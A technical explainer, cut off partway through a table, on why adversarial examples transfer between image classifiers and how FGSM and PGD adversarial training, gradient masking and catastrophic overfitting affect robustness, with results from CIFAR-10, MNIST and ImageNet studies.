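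$$w^\top w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,(w^\top x_i + b) \;\ge\; \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i > 0$$

We can add the offset $b$ inside the sum because the $\alpha_i y_i$ sum to zero. Since $w^\top w^*$ is positive, moving an input far enough along $-y\,w^*$ changes the prediction of every linear classifier that fits the data. A shift just longer than the largest possible margin makes each of them misclassify at least one training point.

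The data guarantee that a shared direction exists, but an ordinary transfer attack can still fail because the surrogate's gradient may point elsewhere. Two classifiers' weight vectors can both have a positive component along $w^*$ and still be orthogonal to each other, in which case an ℓ2 gradient step on one leaves the other's margin unchanged.

Charles and colleagues also covered classifiers trained on separate samples of $n$ points from the same source. With probability at least $1 - 4/n^2$, one direction is adversarial for both classifiers on at least

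$$(1-2\rho)\,n - 2BR\sqrt{n} - 4\sqrt{n \ln n}$$

points of each sample. Here $\rho$ is the share of points that a classifier does not get right with a margin of at least 1, $B$ limits the length of the weights and $R$ limits the length of the inputs. With 10,000 points and $\rho = 0.05$, the guarantee covers about 5,800 points if $BR = 10$, and none if $BR$ is above 39.

For neural networks, the result covers only two-layer networks with two classes, ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and no negative weights in the output layer. In such a network, the region of inputs assigned to class −1 is convex, meaning it has no dents. If the network fits the training data, a line from a training point in class −1 to one in class +1 must leave this region. Because the region is convex, moving far enough in the same direction from any other point in it also leads out. This direction therefore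 changes the classification of every input assigned to class −1, in every such network that fits the data.

The theorem does not limit the size of the perturbation, so the attacker might have to turn a 3 almost completely into a 7. Most real networks also have output weights of both signs. The result shows that shared training data constrain the networks it covers, but it does not explain why small perturbations transfer.

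### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation that does address small perturbations. They argue that image datasets contain many patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Standard training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, so separate models learn to rely on the same fragile ones.

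They define a feature as a function $g$ that assigns a number to each input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is a robust feature if it stays correlated with the label under the worst permitted perturbation of each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,g(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

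A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test.

An example with two-number inputs shows why a classifier would rely on a non-robust feature. Suppose the first number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two numbers are equally informative, because the classes overlap equally in each. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed, the best classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Its average margin is $1 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.1 = 2$. Moving both numbers by 0.2 toward the other class lowers the margin by 2.2, and 2.0 of that comes from the second number.

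Ilyas and colleagues analysed the general case, in which the two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which depend only on the distribution. Two models trained on separate large samples would therefore learn nearly the same weights, including large weights on the same fragile features. An accurate classifier also gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little, which helps explain why the alignment with the class averages in the digit experiment was well below 1.

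### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features. They chose a new class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

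In one version, the new class was chosen at random. In another, a fixed rule gave all images of one class the same wrong label.

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The fixed-rule result is lower than the random-label result but more convincing. With random labels, the perturbations might contain faint traces of the new class's robust features, and a later analysis by Gabriel Goh found that these could account for a small part of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible objects would get the clean test images wrong, because those objects always had the wrong label in training. The network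 must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned carried over to ordinary photographs.

If two designs rely on the same non-robust features, a network of one design should learn well from perturbations computed on the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the fixed-rule dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that reached higher accuracy on clean images after this training were also misled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples after standard training. Five designs are a small sample, and something else might explain both differences, but the result fits the theory.

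Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer between models, and networks could not learn a good classifier from them. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single model, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. The feature account explains transferable adversarial examples better than it explains adversarial examples in general.

### Gradient alignment, gradient size and loss variance

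Non-robust features are hard to list for a real network, but gradients are easy to compute. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used them to separate three influences on transfer. Let $L_s$ and $L_t$ be the losses of the surrogate and the target. Under an ℓ2 budget and the linear approximation behind FGSM, an attack computed on the surrogate raises the target's loss by

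$$\Delta L_t \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_t\|_2 \cdot R, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla_x L_s^\top \nabla_x L_t}{\|\nabla_x L_s\|_2\,\|\nabla_x L_t\|_2}$$

$R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. $\|\nabla_x L_t\|_2$ is the size of the target's input gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small input changes, whatever their source. With an ℓ∞ budget, the corresponding increase is $\varepsilon\,\nabla_x L_t^\top \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_s)$, the formula for two linear classifiers with gradients in place of weights.

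The third influence is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input, measured across surrogates trained on different samples $D$:

$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[L_s(x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[L_s(x,y)\big]^2$$

A multi-step attack climbs to a peak of the surrogate's loss. If the peaks move whenever the attacker trains the surrogate on a new sample of data, the peak that the attack found probably does not exist in the target's loss.

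Demontis and colleagues tested these factors on MNIST 8s and 9s. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeated the experiment ten times. For each type of classifier, they trained a more regularised and a less regularised version. Regularisation penalises complex solutions, usually by keeping the weights small, and produces smoother functions.

Less regularised targets had larger input gradients and were easier to attack. This comparison holds only within one type of classifier, since the logistic model with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable overall. More regularised surrogates had lower loss variance, and their examples transferred better. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it.

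Gradient alignment correlated with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a white-box attack. This ratio is close to a normalised transfer rate, so alignment predicts the quantity the similarity argument is about. The main findings also held on DREBIN, where the attack could only add features to malicious apps. An attacker cannot compute alignment with a target whose gradients are hidden.

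A high transfer rate can also come from the target's sensitivity alone, as with the random forests that were so easily misled by adversarial examples from a convolutional network. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that classified a digit as an 8 if one pixel was above 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the answer from 9 to 8. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it will probably cross some such threshold whichever surrogate produced it. On DREBIN, where the attack changed only a few features, random forests were much more robust.

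### Transfer in one direction only

Transfer rates between two models often differ by direction, even though the distance between their boundaries is the same in both directions. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet networks, found that adversarial examples from VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, while examples from Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG-16. Charles and colleagues saw a similar imbalance on MNIST. Examples computed on neural networks caused errors in linear SVMs, but examples computed on the SVMs caused only slightly more errors in neural networks than random noise did.

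This is evidence that similarity does not fully explain transfer, though similarity may still matter. Gradient alignment is the same in both directions, but the target's gradient size and the surrogate's loss variance can change when the models swap roles. The four-weight example is also asymmetric, since the step against $w_1$ lowers the margin of $w_2$ by 0.4, while a step against $w_2$ lowers the margin of $w_1$ by only 0.2.

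### Two accurate models with different weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues built a dataset to show that shared data does not always lead to shared adversarial examples. They began with linear and quadratic models that distinguished MNIST 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy. Adversarial examples made with a gradient step of ℓ2 length 4 transferred between the models more than 60% of the time.

They then allowed pixels to take negative values and altered two pixels in the centre of each image. In every 3, one was positive and the other negative. In every 7, both had the same sign. This is an XOR pattern, in which neither pixel alone carries any information about the digit, but the two together identify it.

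A linear model adds up weighted pixels and cannot represent whether two pixels have the same sign, so it continued to rely on the shape of the digit. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and their product predicts the label perfectly. Ordinary gradient steps still caused errors in the linear model, and changing whether the two signs matched caused errors in the quadratic model. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model. An attacker could fool both models by combining the perturbations, but would have to know about both weaknesses.

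The class-mean theorem does not apply here because its preserved-direction condition does not hold. In the quadratic model's features, the product of the two pixels separates the classes, but shifting an image along the difference between the classes' average images hardly changes that product. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves this way. It still shows that training on the same data produces similar boundaries only if the models can use the same patterns and do use them.

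### Why similarity does not settle single cases

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici argue against using the overall similarity between models to predict whether a particular adversarial example will transfer. Where training data are sparse, a boundary's position depends partly on the network's random initial weights.

To test this, they repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights, and attacked the same photographs on both with identical settings. The outcomes for matching examples agreed 80% of the time, but mostly because many examples misled no target. Without those examples, agreement fell to 27%.

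The attack partly explains the low agreement, since it again produced examples that barely cross the surrogate's boundary. Even so, average gradient alignment or average distance between boundaries can predict only a transfer rate, not the outcome for a particular image.

### Different wrong answers

Two models can also misclassify the same adversarial example in different ways. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) define a "same mistake" as one where the target gives the same wrong class as the surrogate, and a "different mistake" as one where it gives another wrong class. They found that adversarial examples tend to cause same mistakes, though a substantial share cause different ones. On CIFAR-10, models with closer boundaries were misled more often and made the same mistake more often, which supports the similarity argument.

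On a dataset of 100 aircraft types, when untargeted attacks led the surrogate and target to make different mistakes, both tended to choose aircraft from the same manufacturer. The target seems to have picked up the same kind of pattern as the surrogate and matched it to a neighbouring type. When targeted attacks made on ResNet-18 misled VGG-16, the two models made the same mistake in only 6% to 10% of cases, though chance would give 1%.

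Waseda and colleagues argue that models make different mistakes because they use non-robust features differently. To test this, they perturbed CIFAR-10 images so that a ResNet-18 classified each image as one chosen class and a VGG-16 classified it as another, which worked for 95.4% of the images. They then trained new networks on these images, as in the mislabelling experiment. When the labels were the classes chosen for VGG-16, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0% on clean test images, while a new ResNet-18 reached 10.2%, no better than guessing. When the labels were the classes chosen for ResNet-18, both designs learned, scoring 53.9% and 51.3%. The perturbations thus contained patterns that VGG-16 could learn from but ResNet-18 could not, at least with the training settings tested.

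One mathematical example uses 1,000 weak features, each shifted slightly towards the correct class. One linear classifier gives the later features more weight and another gives the earlier ones more weight, and both are over 99% accurate. If an attacker reverses only the first half of the features, the classifier that favours the later ones stays over 90% accurate while the other falls below 10%. An ordinary FGSM attack on either classifier would mislead both, because all the weights that matter are positive in both and the attack would reverse every feature. The example proves that a perturbation can mislead one accurate model without misleading another, but a typical transfer attack won't necessarily find such a perturbation.

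### Models that learn in other ways

The shared weakness may come from the data and the training objective together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features are useful mainly within one kind of training and lose much of their value in others, such as self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between these kinds of training, whereas data alone should produce the same weakness in all of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly proposes that robust features are more universal across networks than non-robust ones.

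Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, draw the opposite conclusion from attacks on classifiers that use hand-designed features. The input to these classifiers was a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records the strength of edges in each direction for each part of an image, rather than the pixels themselves. The attacks used a VGG-16 network as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

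With the best HOG settings, FGSM examples reduced the accuracy of a kernel SVM from 86.2% to 59.8% and that of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 71.6% to 59.7%. The accuracy of AlexNet, an ordinary convolutional network, fell from about 90% to 77%. FGSM did more damage than PGD for all four types of classical classifier at all eight settings. Hsain and colleagues suggest that FGSM's single step more directly disturbs edges, which HOG records.

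These figures are weaker evidence of shared features than they look. Hsain and colleagues perturbed the training images and appear to report accuracies for those same images. In cross-validation, which tests a classifier on images held out from training, the kernel SVM scored only 33% on clean images with the basic HOG settings, compared with 74% in the main results. A classifier that has largely memorised its training images may lose accuracy after almost any change to them. Adding random noise of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from this general sensitivity, but they report no such test.

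## FGSM training hides the gradient and barely moves the boundary

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their distance measurements on two MNIST networks to test how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary. The surrogate was a standard model, and the target was an adversarially trained one. For adversarial training, they cite the 2014 FGSM method.

### How far the boundary moves

In the adversarial direction, the average inter-boundary distance was 0.32 with an undefended target and 0.63 with the adversarially trained one. The gap also widened towards another class and in random directions. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the digit on average, so the length needed to cross both boundaries is on average at most

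$$1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27$$

The attack's budget was an ℓ2 length of 5, more than twice as much, so the average perturbation still went well past the target's boundary.

One pair of networks is enough to show that FGSM training can leave two boundaries close together. Another architecture, dataset or training budget might produce a wider gap, so this result does not establish how far FGSM training moves boundaries in general. The rise to 0.63 also does not show whether the target's boundary moved away from the digits or towards them.

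As with two undefended networks, the attacker's budget matters. On these averages, a perturbation of length 2.1 would be enough to fool the undefended target but might not fool the defended one.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the defence leaves the boundary in roughly the same place but damages the gradient that white-box attacks rely on. Later that year, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how single-step training produces this gradient masking.

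### Two ways to lower the FGSM training loss

FGSM training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with the loss after a single gradient step:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)\Big]$$

The parameters $\theta$ affect this objective twice. They determine the loss at the perturbed image, and they also determine the gradient that selects the perturbed image. Training can therefore lower the objective in two ways:

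- **Robust solution:** the loss becomes low at every point within the budget, so no adversarial examples remain.
- **Degenerate solution:** the gradient at $x$ changes so that the single step ends where the loss is already low. The points with high loss stay where they were.

The objective is equally low in both cases, and a flexible enough network can reach either.

A tiny bend in the loss surface is enough for the degenerate solution. Suppose that changing one pixel by $t$ gives a two-class classifier the loss $0.5 + 4t$, and that the budget is 0.1. The classifier gives the wrong answer when the loss exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which happens when $t$ is above 0.048. The slope at $t = 0$ is 4, so FGSM moves to $t = 0.1$, where the loss is 0.9 and the answer is wrong. Now suppose that training adds a fine ripple:

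$$\ell(t) = 0.5 + 4t - 0.008\,\sin(1000\,t)$$

The ripple changes the loss by at most 0.008 and moves the boundary by at most 0.002. However, the slope at $t = 0$ is now $4 - 8 = -4$, so FGSM moves to $t = -0.1$ and the training loss falls from 0.9 to about 0.1. But nearly all the old adversarial examples still work. An attacker who first moves to a random nearby point also has a good chance of finding a step that raises the loss, because the slope is positive at about two thirds of the points within the budget.

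Tramèr and colleagues looked for this kind of curvature in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues used Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability instead of away from the correct class, with perturbations of up to 16/256.

On a standard Inception v3, one Step-LL step reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached. On the adversarially trained version, it reached only 7%, and the cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat around the images. Instead, the gradient was a poor guide to where the high-loss points were.

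### White-box and transferred attacks on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked this network and an Inception ResNet v2 they had trained the same way. They used 10,000 random test images and a budget of 16/256. The table gives error rates.

| Target | Clean images | White-box single step | Single step from Inception v4 | White-box, random step first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% |
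| Inception v3, Step-LL-trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL-trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% |

Adversarial training of Inception v3 prevented only about a third of the extra errors caused by adversarial examples transferred from Inception v4. These examples raise the error rate above its clean-image level by 21.8 percentage points in the standard network and by 14.3 points in the adversarially trained network. The white-box single-step attack adds only 4.6 points in the adversarially trained network, so the defence looks almost complete if it is judged by that attack alone.

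Kurakin and colleagues expected their network to resist transfer attacks because it withstood single-step attacks and multi-step examples transferred poorly. They had not accounted for single-step examples computed on a different model, which avoid the network's misleading gradient. In the worst case over a wider range of transferred attacks, an Inception v3 trained with Step-LL had an error rate of 40.8%, compared with 51.2% for the standard version.

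These error rates are consistent with a boundary that has moved only a little, but they do not measure how far it moved. The direct evidence on distance still comes from the pair of MNIST networks.

### The random-step attack

The figures in the last column of the table come from an attack designed to escape the curvature around the image. It spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step from the new point:

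$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$
$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

This is the FGSM version. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues used the corresponding Step-LL version with $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$. It still computes only one gradient and spends half of the budget following it, yet the error rate of the Step-LL-trained Inception v3 rose from 26.6% to 64.8%.

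An attack with two gradient steps caused 58.3% errors on the same network, so a random first step worked better than a first step along the network's own gradient. On the Step-LL-trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps caused slightly more errors than the attack with a random first step, at 41.6% against 37.5%.

The random step also strengthened the attack on standard networks, so there is some curvature near the images even without adversarial training. But it made examples transfer less well: examples from Inception v4 gave the Step-LL-trained Inception v3 an error rate of 31.4% with the random step and 36.3% without it.

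Tramèr and colleagues repeated their count of orthogonal adversarial directions under an ℓ∞ budget. For about 80% of images, they found no adversarial direction aligned with the Step-LL-trained Inception v3's gradient, even at budgets of 10/256 or more. For most of the other images, they found at least 90 such directions, and they stopped searching at 100. A search guided by a misleading gradient will miss adversarial examples, so finding none for 80% of images does not show that those images are safe.

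Most of the MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested showed the same pattern after FGSM training. One convolutional network misclassified 3.7% of white-box FGSM examples, 17.1% when a random step came first, and up to 29.3% of examples transferred from other networks. The exception was a network trained with a random fifth of the pixels dropped at each step. It misclassified 11.6% of white-box examples and at most 8.9% of transferred ones. When they trained it without dropping pixels, the white-box figure fell to 4.3% and the highest transfer figure rose to 17.9%. Dropping pixels varies the training perturbations, which probably makes a bend at one particular point less useful. Dropping pixels did little for the other architectures.

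### A sign of gradient masking

These results suggest a test for gradient masking. If adversarial examples made on a surrogate cause more errors than a white-box attack with the same budget on the same images, the white-box attack is missing adversarial examples, and gradient masking is the likely cause.

A normalised transfer rate above 1 is the warning sign. The rate from Inception v4 to the Step-LL-trained Inception v3 is $36.3 / 26.6 \approx 1.4$, or about 3 if we first subtract the errors on clean images.

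A rate below 1 does not rule out gradient masking, because the surrogate may be poor. The result also depends on the white-box attack. With the random-step attack, white-box examples caused more errors than transferred ones on all five ImageNet networks, so the warning sign of masking disappeared. The two adversarially trained networks had not changed, but their misleading gradients affected this attack less.

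### Single-step-trained models as surrogates

Gradient masking also makes a model a weak surrogate. Step-LL examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused an error rate of 31.1% on a standard Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from the standard Inception v3. Because Inception v4 had never trained on adversarial examples, the gap is evidence that the adversarially trained network had done more than learn to recognise the perturbations used in its training.

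The weakness did not appear on every target. Examples from the Step-LL-trained Inception ResNet v2 caused a 35.9% error rate on the Step-LL-trained Inception v3, about the same as examples from the standard networks. PGD-trained models, whose gradients are much more informative, can be strong surrogates.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training does not always end in the degenerate solution, and a network may become robust before it gets there. *Fast is better than free* gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a sudden collapse in which a network loses nearly all its robustness to PGD within a few passes through the training data (epochs), while continuing to withstand FGSM. The paper's CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 show how sensitive the outcome is to the details of training:

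| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

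Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse, which happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured how much the gradient changes near an image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

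Here $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget. The value is 1 if the loss is linear around the image. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so after the collapse the gradient at an image was almost useless for predicting the loss nearby.

Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss. A single FGSM step therefore solved the inner maximization almost as well as PGD, and the robustness was real, at least as measured by PGD. The high FGSM accuracy after the collapse came from gradient masking.

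Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient measure from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to individual filters in deep networks.

### Why a random start helps

*Fast is better than free* attributed the benefit of a random start to more varied perturbations. FGSM from the clean image changes nearly every pixel by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD training perturbation to the same extremes. These networks reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so varied perturbations were not essential.

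They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. After a random start and a step of size $\alpha$, clipping brings the perturbation back within the budget. For an image with $d$ pixel values, its average ℓ2 length is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\;\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With a random start and a step size of $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$, the FGSM perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of about $0.89\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. At a budget of 8/255, a plain FGSM step of about 7/255 has the same length. The shorter length makes the single step more reliable because a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Training with plain FGSM steps of 7/255, without a random start, gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% with the random start. Both figures are for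 training stopped before any collapse.

A random start therefore only postpones the problem. On CIFAR-10 it prevented collapse up to a budget of 9/255 but failed at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that in a longer training run, the random start delayed collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. They also saw 2-step PGD training collapse at larger budgets. Collapse seems to depend on whether the attack still approximates the inner maximum over the distance it covers.

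On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at perturbation budgets of 2/255 or 4/255. Kurakin and colleagues trained their network with budgets up to about four times as large, which may be why its gradients were so misleading.

The strongest evidence that single-step training can produce real robustness comes from exact verification, not attacks. *Fast is better than free* trained small MNIST networks and used an exact solver to check whether any perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel could change their answers. The solver proved that 96.8% of the test digits were safe for the network trained with random-start FGSM, and 96.7% for the PGD-trained network. Gradient masking cannot inflate these results, because the solver does not use gradients to search for adversarial examples. Exact checking was too slow for larger networks or larger perturbations.

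### Recent explanations of the collapse

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that during the collapse, the network almost completely loses the features it had learned to share between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the collapse by comparing the training perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern that makes a network give a particular response.

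*SORA* found that a collapsed network can overfit to the length of the step as well as its direction. A network trained at 8/255 stayed highly accurate against FGSM steps of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. An attacker could therefore succeed with a smaller perturbation when the full one fails.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a plain FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along this path, while robustness fell by about three quarters. The loss therefore barely favored the robust weights over the collapsed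 ones, which is consistent with the FGSM objective having two solutions.

Gradient masking can also defeat short multi-step attacks. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a 3-step PGD attack rose to 86% while 10-step PGD was breaking the network. A test with only a few steps would therefore have made the failing defence look as if it were improving.

### When single-step training gives real robustness

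In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty training methods using the same networks and schedule. They tested the trained networks with several attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and LIET removes label information from the starting perturbation.

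| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 seconds |
| NuAT (single-step) | 50.10% | 2,937 seconds |
| LIET (single-step) | 49.99% | 2,605 seconds |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 1,902 seconds |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 seconds |

The best single-step methods nearly match PGD training with well under half the computation. Pan and Yao tested the version of each network that did best against 10-step PGD on held-out images, so the 37.28% for plain FGSM is its robustness before any collapse. A developer who kept the final network could end up with almost no robustness.

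Pan added a safeguard to a single-step method, resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images fell more than 8 points below its best value. The method reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10. Two of four training runs collapsed without the safeguard and none of four did with it, but a collapse rate of up to 53% is still consistent with so few runs. The check can also miss a failure. In another run, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared. The safeguard did not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

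A method that works on one dataset can fail on another. NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaged weights reached 26.90%. N-FGSM, which uses a wider random start, reached 47.77% on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's tests. In tests reported in *SORA*, it reached only 1.90% on PathMNIST medical images. The *SORA* method, which shortens the step when the loss surface bends, reached 35.54% on PathMNIST. Plain FGSM training ended at zero on a 100-class subset of ImageNet at 8/255.

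Single-step training can therefore give real robustness when the budget is small, as on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, or when an added safeguard keeps the gradient informative. Developers still need to test each trained network with a long multi-step attack and at least one attack that doesn't rely on its gradients.

When the robustness is real, the boundary must have moved. A standard network has a boundary very close to almost every photograph, but a network that withstands every perturbation of up to 8/255 on half of its test images has no boundary within that distance of those images. The small displacement that Tramèr and colleagues measured in 2017 therefore came from one network given an early form of FGSM training, and it does not set a limit on what single-step training can do.

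## PGD training moves the boundary and blocks most attacks from standard surrogates

A network can lower the FGSM training loss just by distorting its gradient at the clean image. That rarely works against PGD, because PGD takes several steps. PGD training therefore has to lower the loss around the image as well, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image.

### Why a stronger inner maximisation moves the boundary

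PGD usually starts at a random point and recalculates the gradient after each step, so it would miss high-loss points only if the network's gradients were misleading across much of the permitted region. Attacks of two or three steps do sometimes miss these points for this reason, but attacks with more steps are more likely to find them. Once the loss is low throughout the region, the decision boundary must lie outside it.

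Mądry and colleagues justify the outer step of the training with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss for one image and $\delta^*$ the perturbation that produces it:

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The second equation holds if the loss is smooth in $\theta$ and $\delta^*$ is the only maximiser. In that case, an ordinary training step on the worst adversarial example also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks do not quite meet these conditions, because ReLU units have kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that the step still lowers the loss at the example PGD found, and the adversarial loss fell steadily in their training runs. The theorem does not justify training on an attack that misses the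 maximum, as FGSM can.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the permitted perturbations of an image fill a box around it. PGD training has to separate these boxes, while standard training only has to separate the images. A straight line that separates the images may still cut through many boxes. A boundary that goes around them all is more complicated and needs a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues PGD-trained very small MNIST networks, the networks gave every digit the same label, although standard training could make them accurate.

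Their larger MNIST network shows one way to keep the boundary out of the boxes. Its first layer had 32 filters but used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect on the layers above. Most of an MNIST image is black, which makes this a strong defence. The researchers then built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD made that network misclassify every test image.

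### The first transfer results on CIFAR-10

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between CIFAR-10 networks of two sizes, a simple ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. They trained each size on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. The table gives the target's accuracy on 7-step PGD examples at 8/255. In the last three columns, the surrogate had the same size as the target but different starting weights.

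| Target | Clean images | White-box | Standard surrogate | FGSM-trained surrogate | PGD-trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, standard | 92.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 71.6% | 71.8% |
| Simple, FGSM-trained | 87.4% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 40.3% | 58.4% |
| Simple, PGD-trained | 79.4% | 47.1% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 57.7% |
| Wide, standard | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% |
| Wide, FGSM-trained | 90.3% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
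| Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% |

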